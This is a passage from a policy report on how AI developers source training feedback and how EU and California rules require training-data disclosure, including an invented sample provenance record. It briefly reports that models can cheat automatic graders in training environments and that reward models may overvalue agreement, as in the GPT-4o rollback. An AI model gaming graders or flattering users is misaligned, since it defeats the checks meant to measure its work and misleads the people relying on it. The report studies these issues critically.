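Dagher cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that these labs make up for China's immature data industry by collecting the outputs of American models. This is closer to AI feedback than to logged feedback, so the labs do not seem to have fallen back on cheap logs. We would expect this if models are the cheapest substitute for human labellers.

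AI companies can log feedback from their own users cheaply, but some also pay high prices for other companies' logs. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of China's data companies, reports that sellers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of what a user did in an app. It also reports that when the founder of a profitable app asked a friend at DeepSeek where models were heading, the friend suggested selling data instead of building products.

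The same investigation found that Chinese labs are becoming more careful about buying data. They have begun to calculate the return on each purchase and to run ablations, in which they train a model with and without a dataset to see whether it helped. They have also blacklisted vendors whose data was poor. An ablation is an experiment, and it lets managers see poor data when they would otherwise know only the price. It can't reveal every bias, because if the lab scores both models with a flawed outcome measure, data that raises the score without improving the model may look like a good purchase.

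#### Training environments

Developers have also started buying training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks and an automatic grader scores the results. For example, a model might have to summarize revenue by region in a copy of a spreadsheet program. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in this industry for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Anthropic has not confirmed this. Dagher writes that labs spend billions a year on environments and cites Epoch AI, but Barber and Denain give no such total.

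A single contract is often worth six or seven figures a quarter. Developers pay four to five times as much for an exclusive environment as for a shared one.

Such sums are small next to the cost of computation, which weakens the claim about budgets. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on computation for research and development at around $19 billion. They also cite an estimate that training a model on one task uses about $2,400 of computation, while the task itself usually costs $200 to $2,000. A developer that saves $500 by buying a worse task may waste $2,400 by training on it. Such a developer has a strong reason to pay for quality, even when money is short.

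The same reasoning applies to feedback from people. The more a company spends on computation for each judgement, the less it gains from a cheaper judgement. But this incentive protects only against faults the developer can see. The people Barber and Denain interviewed worried most about graders that models can cheat, because the cheating shows up when someone reads the model's work. It is much harder to notice that a reward model slightly overvalues agreement.

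Developers can also use logs of user activity to build training environments. Barber and Denain mention Cursor as a company that can turn its users' data into training tasks. When a developer does this, an automatic check scores the model's work, so users' tastes affect what the model practises but not how it is scored.

### The purchase of Statsig

OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it was buying Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and turns features on for selected groups of users. The $1.1 billion price equalled Statsig's valuation in its most recent funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025). Lord thought a leading company spent about that much on human data in a year.

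OpenAI was already a Statsig customer and could run tests before it bought the company. OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025) gives faster experimentation across its products as a reason for the purchase, but SiliconANGLE describes the deal as just as much about hiring. Statsig had 155 employees, and its founder, Vijaye Raji, took charge of product engineering for ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex.

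OpenAI would not have bought Statsig if it were trying to avoid randomized tests. But Statsig's customers mostly test software features, and OpenAI has not said how many of its own tests compare models. The purchase came four months after the GPT-4o rollback, where OpenAI had needed a better outcome measure. Faster testing makes that problem worse if a company still counts return visits as success.

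### New rules on training with users' chats

Five large companies have changed how they may use what people type into their AI products.

| Company | Change | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In March 2023, stopped training on data from its programming interface by default. In April 2023, let ChatGPT users switch off chat history and, with it, training on new chats | Customers' control over their data |
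| Meta | From May 2025, trained on European adults' public posts and their questions to Meta AI, unless they objected | Models that reflect European languages and cultures |
| Google | From September 2025, used a sample of the files people upload to Gemini, if they leave a setting on | Improving its services |
| Anthropic | In August 2025, asked users of its consumer plans to allow training on new and resumed chats, with the switch set to "on" | Better detection of harmful content, and better coding and reasoning |
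| GitHub | From April 2026, trained on individual Copilot users' prompts, code and accepted suggestions, unless they opt out | Models that understand how developers really work |

Anthropic changed its policy the most. It had previously kept ordinary consumer chats out of training unless a user sent feedback or the safety team flagged a conversation. If users agree to training, it now keeps their data for up to five years instead of 30 days. Its announcement gave an example of what amounts to logged feedback, in which a programmer creates a useful training signal by debugging code with a model.

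Four of the five changes let companies use more data, which matches the second prediction. OpenAI's change let it use less, though it had already been training on most consumer chats. Around the time of its change, Google also introduced temporary chats, which it does not use for training.

None of the companies gave the price of labels as a reason. They might not admit to that motive, but the timing is also evidence against it. Anthropic widened its use of chats within weeks of the report that it was considering spending more than $1 billion on environments, so it was adding sources rather than replacing an expensive one with a cheap one.

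We can also infer little about how a company uses chats from its right to train on them. It may use them as prompts and pay annotators to judge the answers, as Meta did for its AI characters, or it may use them to train a filter for harmful content. The user's taste serves as a judgement only when the company uses the user's reaction as the reward.

The new rules make the logs less representative. Business customers' contracts with Anthropic and GitHub keep their data out of training, and anyone else can opt out. The remaining data comes from individuals who agreed or never looked at the setting. If lawyers use a chatbot mainly through their firms, the log will contain few of their reactions, and a reward model trained on it will learn what legal answers should look like from non-lawyers.

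### The unpublished mix of signals

To tell whether logs are growing relative to other sources, a researcher would need to know what share of a model's reward came from each source and how that share changed from one model to the next. Total spending isn't enough, because logs and other sources may both be growing.

No leading developer is known to publish the reward signals and weights used to train the models it sells. OpenAI has named some of its signals but not their weights. Cursor gives a simplified reward for Tab and says the real one is more complicated. Meta's paper on love reactions comes closest, since it gives exact weights for three test versions, though not for a finished product.

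Developers have a commercial reason not to disclose how they train their models. Perrigo reports that companies closely guard what they ask their experts to do, because methods spread and each month of secrecy can prolong a lead. When Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, Google and OpenAI reportedly began winding down their work with the firm. One of Scale's competitors said labs were rushing to other vendors because they feared rivals would learn what data they use. A company that will drop a major supplier to hide its data is unlikely to publish the proportions voluntarily.

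## What developers must now disclose about training feedback

The European Union and California now require AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, including data from users. Neither requires developers to disclose how much weight they gave users' reactions in training, or whether they chose at random which answers those users saw.

### The European Union's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe must publish a summary of what it trained the model on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form this summary must take. The duty has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, when developers use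 feedback.

Feedback can appear in three places on the form. Under "user data", the developer answers two yes-or-no questions: whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those products in general terms. AI feedback belongs under "synthetic data", where the developer names any models on the market that generated the data and gives some information about any other models it used. Paid labels belong under "other sources", where the developer writes a short description.

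The form has no separate place for the amount of feedback. The developer picks one of three size ranges for all of its text combined, and the highest starts at 10 trillion tokens. A million comparisons of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion tokens, or a ten-thousandth of that. A developer could therefore collect ten times as much feedback without ticking a different box. The European Commission chose not to require the exact mix of sources, to protect trade secrets. It requires more detail about web pages. A large developer must list the top 10 percent of the domains it collected, by amount of content.

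The developer of the medical chatbot with the misleading log would tick "yes" for user interactions, and so would a rival that flipped a coin to choose each answer's style. The form also would not distinguish between Meta's moderate and aggressive training on love reactions, although the aggressive version lost four times as much helpfulness.

A developer must update its summary when further training makes the answers out of date, normally every six months. But a developer may be able to change how it uses feedback without changing any answer. If the rule had applied to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI could probably have added thumbs ratings as a reward signal without changing its summary, because it already trained on users' chats.

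### What OpenAI and Google published

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated September 2, the day before the model reached the European market. OpenAI answered "no" to the question about training on interactions with the model itself, presumably because the model was new, but "yes" to the one about other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex. Someone who read only the first answer might conclude that OpenAI does not train on chats.

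In the summary, OpenAI explains that, subject to users' settings, it "may use interactions to train our models, including GPT-6 Astra". That wording covers both prompts that OpenAI gave to paid annotators and thumbs-up ratings that it used as rewards. The summary does not contain the words "feedback", "rating" or "preference". OpenAI disclosed more about its reward signals in its blog posts about the GPT-4o rollback than in this legally required summary.

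On paid work, OpenAI writes that it and its vendors create data to improve its models, and gives one example: "we worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work". It does not say how many professionals there were, what fields they worked in, or whether they wrote answers or judged them. It names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of synthetic data, but does not say whether any of them judged GPT-6 Astra's answers.

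Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is slightly more explicit. It lists "reinforcement learning data, and human-preference data" among the contents of post-training, and mentions users' chats with Gemini Apps. But Google does not specify whether the preferences come from hired raters or from users choosing between two answers. The summary also covers a family of models, from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, so it would not reveal a change in feedback from one model to the next.

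### A fuller form that the public cannot see

Developers must also keep more detailed records for regulators. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form for them. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to keep the records. Some developers of openly licensed models are exempt.

The form is much more relevant to feedback. Developers describe their main training steps and "what the model is designed to optimise for" (400 words recommended), and explain their key design choices (200 words recommended). They also describe how they obtained their data, including the "methods and resources used to annotate data". Another entry covers measures against "identifiable biases" in the data. Developers could describe confounding there, but the instructions do not mention it.

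The form's sample answer shows how little detail a developer might give. It describes a model "post-trained on a dataset of human preferences for 10 epochs", meaning ten passes through the data. Those preferences could have come from paid labels, logged choices or a randomized comparison.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets more precise numbers than the public summary contains, but they still cover all the training data together. Developers report the total to two significant figures. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that total can be off by up to 500 billion tokens in either direction, hundreds of times more than a million comparisons contain.

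Access to the form is limited:

| Who wants the information | What they can get |
|---|---|
| The AI Office | Any entry it needs for its work, after a request that states the legal basis and purpose |
| National regulators | Most entries, but only through the AI Office and only when strictly necessary |
| Companies building products on the model | Some entries, including whether the developer used user data, but not how it annotated data or what it optimised for |
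| The public | Whatever the developer chooses to publish |

A company that builds software for hospitals could therefore learn that a model's training data included user data, but not whether users' approval served as a reward. Regulators must keep what they receive confidential. Developers must keep old versions of the form for ten years after a model goes on the market, so if the entries were detailed enough, the AI Office could look for changes over time in how a company uses feedback.

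### Enforcement in Europe

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to check the public summaries, request corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so companies with a turnover below €500 million face a maximum of €15 million. According to the European Commission, the AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular works in training.

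Enforcement seems to have prompted some companies to publish. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* had earlier found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not published summaries that followed the template. The first version of Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated July 2, 2026, at least seven months after the model reached the European market. The rules require a summary by the day of release.

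The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group, counted the summaries a few days after enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives most of them a C for transparency and between a C− and a D for usefulness. The researchers had trouble finding some of them. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a page it updated later, puts the number of summaries at 80 and cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

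In August, AIAL found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent. Chinese labs spend less on data than the leading American ones, so their summaries would have helped test whether smaller budgets lead developers to rely more on logs.

### California's training-data law

California's law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians, including free ones. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, when the developer collected them and whether it used synthetic data.

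One requirement in California's *Civil Code section 3111* could directly reveal feedback. A developer whose datasets include labels must describe "the types of labels used". A ranking of two answers is a label, and so is a thumbs-up that a developer uses to mark an answer as good. A developer could satisfy this part of the law by listing "rankings by paid annotators" and "thumbs ratings from users". It would not have to say more about who gave the labels or how those people came to see the answers.

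Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* how legislators weakened the bill. After critics raised concerns about feasibility and trade secrets, legislators replaced "a description" of the data with "a high-level summary". They also let developers give the number of data points in general ranges and limited the bill to generative AI.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words. It refers to feedback only in a list of data sources, which includes "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". This phrase puts logged feedback and paid labels in the same category, along with everything else that users type. The document does not name any type of label.

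Shen and colleagues describe Google's statement as similarly brief, although it covers products from Search to YouTube. They find Anthropic's the most detailed of the three. Smaller developers have also published statements. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) divides its proprietary data into commissioned and synthetic datasets. Commissioned datasets may include paid labels, but the term could also refer to text that contractors wrote.

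The law has no penalties of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, and that the state's Justice Department has requested money to do so.

#### The challenge from xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment, and to give up trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a secret it would have to publish.

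In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge objected to the company's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which heard the case on November 18. Popular AI found no decision by November 28, so the law remains in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary suspension xAI requested, and the courts have not yet decided whether the law is constitutional.

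The outcome could affect how much California can make developers disclose about feedback. At the hearing, a judge asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. The reward signals and weights that would reveal a developer's use of logs are also closer to a trade secret than a list of broad data sources is.

#### Other laws

Other laws in force add little. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company collecting people's personal data to tell them why at the time of collection. A chatbot user should therefore learn that the company may train on their chats, but not how much a thumbs-up affects training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which also took effect in January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks and does not require developers to describe their training feedback.

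### What developers disclose voluntarily

Most large developers release each major model with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and testing. They largely decide for themselves what to write about training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which lists "data provided by data-labeling services and paid contractors" and data from users who opted in. Unlike OpenAI's California summary, the card separates paid sources from users, but it does not specify whether the users supplied prompts, judgements or both.

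The report on Anthropic is part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on how much they disclose. Stanford CRFM gave Anthropic the point for data acquisition methods and cited this passage as the most relevant evidence. So a developer can earn that point by naming the kinds of sources it used, without giving their proportions.

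The average score on the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Disclosure about the people who label data has been poor since the first edition in 2023, when developers met only 17 percent of the criteria on data labour.

Researchers and companies have also proposed standard documents that developers could adopt. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published provenance standards in 2024 for describing where a dataset came from, when and how it was produced, and how others may use it. These would help a developer check the origin of labels it buys from a vendor. But they describe the dataset as a whole, not how each rater came to see each answer.

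*Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, goes further. Its questions for a dataset's creators include how many items it contains, who collected the data and how much those people earned. If the dataset is a sample from a larger collection, the creators also explain how they chose the sample and whether it was random. For Chatbot Arena, a datasheet would be a natural place to publish the probability of drawing each pair of models. However, randomly sampling conversations for a dataset is different from randomly assigning answers to users, so a random sample from a confounded log is as confounded as the log itself.

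Only one of these proposals focuses on rewards. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Nathan Lambert and colleagues proposed "reward reports" for systems that learn by reinforcement. Developers would explain what their system optimises, why they chose that goal and how they measure success, then revise the report as the system changes. In a reward report on GPT-4o, OpenAI could have recorded that it had added thumbs ratings to the reward and what effect it expected them to have. The regular revisions would also suit a company that retrains its models as often as Cursor does.

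### What each instrument requires

In the table below, "partly" means a developer must give related information but could comply without answering the column heading's question. For the voluntary instruments, the entries show what a developer would have to provide to complete the document or earn the points.

| Instrument | Source of feedback | Amount | Who gave it | How people came to see the output | Whether anything was randomized | Weight of each signal |
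|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public summary | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| EU documentation form (confidential) | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| California's AB 2013 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| System cards | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Data and Trust Alliance standards | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
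| Datasheets for datasets | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Reward reports | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly |

None of the instruments in the table covers how people came to see the output. Only datasheets address randomization, and they cover how the creators sampled the data but not how they assigned answers to people. No law requires a developer to publish the weight of each signal. The closest legal requirement is the EU's confidential form, which includes an entry on what the model optimises for.

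## Whether disclosure rules or standards are warranted

The case for making developers publish how they gathered their feedback, and how much each kind counted in training, has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot see how a developer gathered its feedback.
2. The way a developer gathers feedback affects how its model behaves.
3. Disclosure would change what developers do or what buyers choose.
4. The gain would exceed the cost.

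The first two have fairly good support. The third is the weakest, because disclosure rules in other fields have often changed little.

### What outsiders can see

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how a market can fail when buyers cannot judge quality. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car of quality *x* at *x* thousand dollars, and a buyer values it at 1.5*x* thousand, so every car should change hands. But at a price of $1,000, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, so they are worth an average of $750 to a buyer, and nobody pays $1,000. The same happens at every other price, so no cars are sold.

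Unlike a car owner, a developer can choose the quality of what it sells. Suppose better feedback costs $5 a year per user and makes a chatbot's advice worth $8 more to that user. If users can't tell the difference, they will pay the same price either way, and a developer that buys the better feedback loses $5 per user.

This argument fits medical or personal advice better than code, where users soon notice many faults. Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. AI companies have valuable brands to protect, but customers can punish a company only for faults they notice.

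Developers reveal very little about their feedback. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions, 34 of them about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most 3 of those 34 points, and Mistral and Midjourney earned none. Average scores fell that year, perhaps partly because the test was harder, as 55 of the questions were new and others had become stricter.

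Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, searched the published documents on six families of models for answers to ten questions about feedback. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had described their early projects in detail, but their later documents contained much less information or none. Meta, for example, reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and described how annotators made them, but for Llama 4 it mentioned only a combination of human data from vendors and synthetic data. Secrecy is one possible reason, but Chalkidis also suggests that developers may have had little new to report, or may have replaced much of their human feedback with AI feedback.

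Even research papers leave out basic facts. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, most of which did not report how often their raters agreed.

One objection to disclosure rules is that developers with good feedback would disclose by choice if users cared. Suppose three developers' feedback is worth $8, $5 and $2 a year to a user. If all three stay silent, users expect the average, $5, so the best developer gains by proving that its feedback is worth $8. Users then expect $3.50 from the other two, so the second developer discloses as well, and users can infer that the third has the worst feedback.

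This reasoning requires proof that is easy to provide and understand, and such proof is hard to produce for training feedback. IBM chose to disclose a great deal and scored 95 out of 100 on the index. But OpenAI and Anthropic attract huge numbers of users while revealing little about their data. Those users may not know how to interpret the lack of disclosure, or they may not mind it. If they don't mind, a disclosure rule would not change what they buy.

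### How much the collection method matters

Small choices about human raters can change the feedback a developer gets. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that showing labellers a single video about what an AI agent could do significantly shifted their preferences.

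Both results concern labels, and changing labels does not necessarily change the finished model much. Meta's training on love reactions is more direct evidence, because raising the weight on one signal lowered the model's helpfulness score by up to 16 percent.

The result also depends on how a developer weights the data. Shen and colleagues point out that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because a developer can give some records more weight than others. A developer could therefore describe its data accurately and still leave out the choice that mattered most, so disclosure about feedback has to cover the weights to be of much use.

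Buyers could also ignore the training and test the model. A hospital can give a chatbot 500 medical questions and have doctors check the answers. It would learn more about accuracy this way than from any description of the feedback. Information about training is most useful for finding faults that such tests miss. In the simulation by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot that encouraged harmful plans in 2 percent of users scored normally on standard tests. A buyer who knew that the developer had trained it on users' approval would have had reason to test for that behaviour.

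### Whether disclosure would change anything

Shen and colleagues describe three fallacies in rules on data transparency and name the shortfall that results from each. Lawmakers assume that the information they require will serve their aim (the specification gap), that companies will provide it accurately (the enforcement gap), and that accurate information will change what people do (the impact gap).

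#### The specification gap

The laws Shen and colleagues examined require only general descriptions of training datasets. But a person who wants to know whether a model was trained on their data needs some way to search the dataset, and an auditor who wants to know whether the data represent a population needs a large random sample or the full dataset.

What developers should disclose about feedback also depends on the rule's aim. A rule to protect annotators would require developers to report pay and working conditions, and a privacy rule would cover consent. Neither would reveal confounding, because that requires developers to report how people came to see the answers they judged. Shen and colleagues recommend giving each disclosure rule a clear aim, since a summary meant to serve every purpose may confuse its readers.

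#### The enforcement gap

US regulators have struggled to keep food labels accurate, though advocates of AI transparency often cite them as a model. In 1994, the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

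A laboratory can check a food label by measuring the vitamins in the food, but nobody can find out how many people rated a chatbot's answers, or what they earned, by questioning the chatbot. Shen and colleagues expect that regulators would have to rely on complaints from workers, vendors or customers who know that a disclosure is false.

Companies may also have more to lose by disclosing than by staying vague. The penalty under California's Unfair Competition Law is at most $2,500 per violation, whereas Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over books. A detailed list of datasets could help someone bring a similar suit. Feedback carries less copyright risk, but a record showing that a company ignored a known bias could help an injured user in court.

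#### The impact gap

Disclosure rules may change nothing even when the information disclosed is accurate. US home buyers receive disclosures on about 50 forms, so many that they struggle to understand the risks, and the forms have not stopped predatory lending. After the United States began requiring labels for sesame, more foods listed it as an ingredient because companies were less likely to be penalized for listing too much than too little. AI developers could similarly state that every model "may" have learned from users' ratings.

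To act on a disclosure, buyers also need an alternative. If every good chatbot trains on thumbs-up ratings, a customer who dislikes the practice can't avoid it without settling for a worse product. Shen and colleagues therefore think disclosures should mainly serve journalists, academics and non-profit groups that can interpret them for others.

In the lawsuit over California's training-data law, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and several AI researchers argue that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its data, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). An essay in Tech Policy Press, *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, gives the example of employers who use AI to screen job applicants and cannot judge their legal risk without this information. xAI replies that it is far from clear how the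 information would be useful to consumers.

Judge Jesus Bernal found xAI's position hard to believe. His ruling, extracted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), gives the example of a customer who wants to know whether a model learned from medical data. But he also wrote that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use for important decisions. Both sides were arguing about training data in general, so their views on feedback can only be inferred.

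There is some indirect evidence that business customers care about disclosure. The three highest scorers on the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. However, these companies may find disclosure easier than a company that trains on millions of consumers' chats.

#### What registration did for clinical trials

Medicine is a more encouraging example, because researchers who run clinical trials now usually have to register each trial publicly and name its main outcome in advance. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined large trials of treatments for heart disease. A significant benefit appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers were registering their trials.

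The likely explanation is that researchers could no longer measure many outcomes and present the most favourable as the main result. But the study compared two periods, and ordinary care for heart patients improved over the same years, which would also have made new treatments less likely to show a benefit.

A US law also requires researchers to report the results of many clinical trials, but enforcement was again a problem. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that, of 4,209 trials whose results were due, researchers had reported only 41 percent on time and 64 percent at all.

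Trial registration probably changed researchers' conduct because they had to commit themselves before they knew the results. A summary of training data, by contrast, describes choices a developer has already made. Requiring developers to name the outcome measure for a release test in advance would be closer to trial registration. It would stop a company that had chosen users' health as its measure from switching to return visits after health failed to improve.

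### What disclosure would cost

xAI's main objection is that disclosure destroys trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company also calls the law a roadmap for competitors. The court accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's claims too general, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026).

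The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries without suing, which suggests that developers can comply without revealing secrets. But OpenAI's summary contains almost no information about its feedback, so a rule that required useful detail might still expose secrets. Jones Walker also notes that California's law covers systems built before it existed, when developers had no warning that they would have to describe their systems.

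Developers could protect some of their secrets by reporting the weight of each feedback signal in broad bands. In Meta's experiment, hearts made up 9 percent of the total weight in the moderate version and 23 percent in the aggressive one. A form with bands of "under 10 percent" and "10 to 30 percent" would distinguish between the two versions without revealing the exact weights.

The privacy risk should be modest if the record contains only totals, although a small group of raters, such as two heart surgeons in one town, might still be identifiable. The underlying logs are a greater concern, because to prove how users came to see each answer, a company would have to keep assignment records that it might otherwise delete.

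The burden would be heaviest for small developers. If preparing a record takes $30,000 of staff time, it adds 18 percent to the $170,000 cost of 100,000 labels from generalists, but only 0.003 percent to a billion-dollar budget for human data. Shen and colleagues warn against burdening small companies while large ones continue as before. Some opponents of California's bill wanted it to cover only high-risk AI. IBM similarly told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, that rules should reflect different levels of risk. In *Standardize and Encourage Information Production* (2024), NTIA agreed that the form and scope of disclosure should suit the audience and the risk, and it supported datasheets and similar documents.

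Disclosure could also lead buyers to treat "randomized" as a sign of quality, even if the test measured something else. OpenAI's randomized test of GPT-4o, for example, found that users liked the model. Companies would then have a reason to run cheap randomized tests of clicks or return visits and advertise them. A disclosure record should therefore always name the outcome measure next to the method of assignment.

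US constitutional law may limit what a rule can require. Judge Bernal thought the most suitable test was whether the law directly advances a substantial public interest without being more extensive than necessary. This is close to asking whether the third and fourth premises are true. In a brief in *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), supporters of the law ask for a test that is easier to meet, which courts have applied to factual statements about products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws.

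A short record that gives weights as ranges seems to demand little enough of large developers to be justified, even though its benefits are uncertain. This reasoning does not support publishing exact weights or requiring the full record from every start-up.

### A sample provenance record

Marlow is an invented chat service that answers everyday and medical questions. Users choose between a "quick" and a "thorough" mode. A one-page record for its latest model might look like this:

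| | Paid comparisons | Thumbs ratings | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | A data vendor | Consumers who allowed training | Another company's model |
| **Amount used** | 60,000 | 400,000 of 1 million collected | 900,000 |
| **Raters** | 100 generalists and 40 nurses | About 250,000 users, none of them business customers | One model, which agreed with the paid raters 74% of the time |
| **Assignment** | Vendor assigned items to raters at random | Users chose the question, the mode and whether to rate | Marlow chose prompts from its logs |
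| **Outcome measure** | Which answer is more accurate and useful | Approval just after reading | Score on a checklist |
| **Weight in training** | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| **Known biases** | Raters favour long answers | Log overstates the appeal of thorough answers by 6 points | Judge favours its own style |

Marlow found the six-point bias with a small experiment. In the log, thorough answers had an approval rate 8 points higher than quick ones. Marlow then assigned the mode at random and collected 4,000 ratings for each, and the gap shrank to 2 points, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

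A hospital and a regulator could use the record to answer some of their questions:

| Question | Answer from the record |
|---|---|
| Did users' approval serve as a reward? | Yes |
| Did chance decide which answers users rated? | Only in the small experiment |
| Did anyone with medical training judge the answers? | Yes, 40 nurses, but not how many comparisons they made |
| Do thumbs ratings count for more than they did in the previous model? | Only if Marlow published a record for that model too |
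| Which signal has the most influence? | Unclear |
| Do patients who follow the advice recover? | Unknown, because Marlow did not measure it |
| Does the model treat vulnerable users differently? | Unknown, because the record contains only averages |
| Are the entries true? | Impossible to tell without access to the logs |

The weights are easy to misread because a signal's influence during training also depends on how much its scores differ between possible answers to the same prompt. Suppose the scores from paid comparisons typically differ by 0.1 and those from thumbs ratings by 0.3. The paid comparisons then contribute 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.055 and the thumbs ratings 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, so the thumbs ratings influence the model more despite their lower weight. Marlow could fix this by putting all its signals on a common scale before reporting the weights.

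Some of the fields in Marlow's record resemble questions in Chalkidis's survey, but Chalkidis also asked who had chosen a model's goals and which goal took priority when two conflicted. The record doesn't include either answer, so a hospital could not tell from it whether the company puts accuracy ahead of user approval.

The record would be most useful for deciding what to ask next. The hospital could ask how Marlow corrected for the six-point bias, and test whether the model gives long answers when short ones would do. A regulator could ask to see the data from the experiment.

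### Comparing the alternatives

Public disclosure is only one way to improve feedback. The table compares it with five others.

| Measure | Incentive it changes | How a developer could evade it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Buyers can reward better feedback | Give vague answers or list everything | Rivals may learn its methods |
| Confidential reporting | A regulator can question risky choices | Give vague answers that nobody checks | Expert staff for the regulator |
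| Required randomized check | The developer must measure a log's bias before training on it | Repeat the check until it passes, or measure an easy outcome | Delay and extra ratings |
| Outside audit | False statements become riskier | Choose a lenient auditor or withhold logs | Fees and access to private data |
| Liability for harm | The developer pays for more of its mistakes | Limit liability by contract, or dispute the cause | Lawsuits, and possibly fewer tests |
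| Public experimental data | Better feedback becomes cheaper | Ignore the data | Public money |

Liability most directly addresses the problem that developers don't bear the full cost of their errors, but it works poorly for harms that are hard to trace. For those harms, confidential reporting seems the best first step. It costs little for large developers, which in Europe must already keep related records, and it protects trade secrets better than publication does.

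#### Confidential reporting

Developers don't want to publish exact weights or descriptions of how users came to see the answers, but they could give both to a regulator. The regulator could then compare companies and check whether those with shrinking budgets rely more on logs, which outsiders can't do now.

Buyers would learn nothing directly, so they would depend entirely on the regulator. Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few AI experts. The agencies that oversee food labels employ many scientists and still find it too expensive to verify large numbers of products. A regulator could save work by examining only signals with a large weight and asking for the data behind a few randomly chosen entries.

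#### A required randomized check

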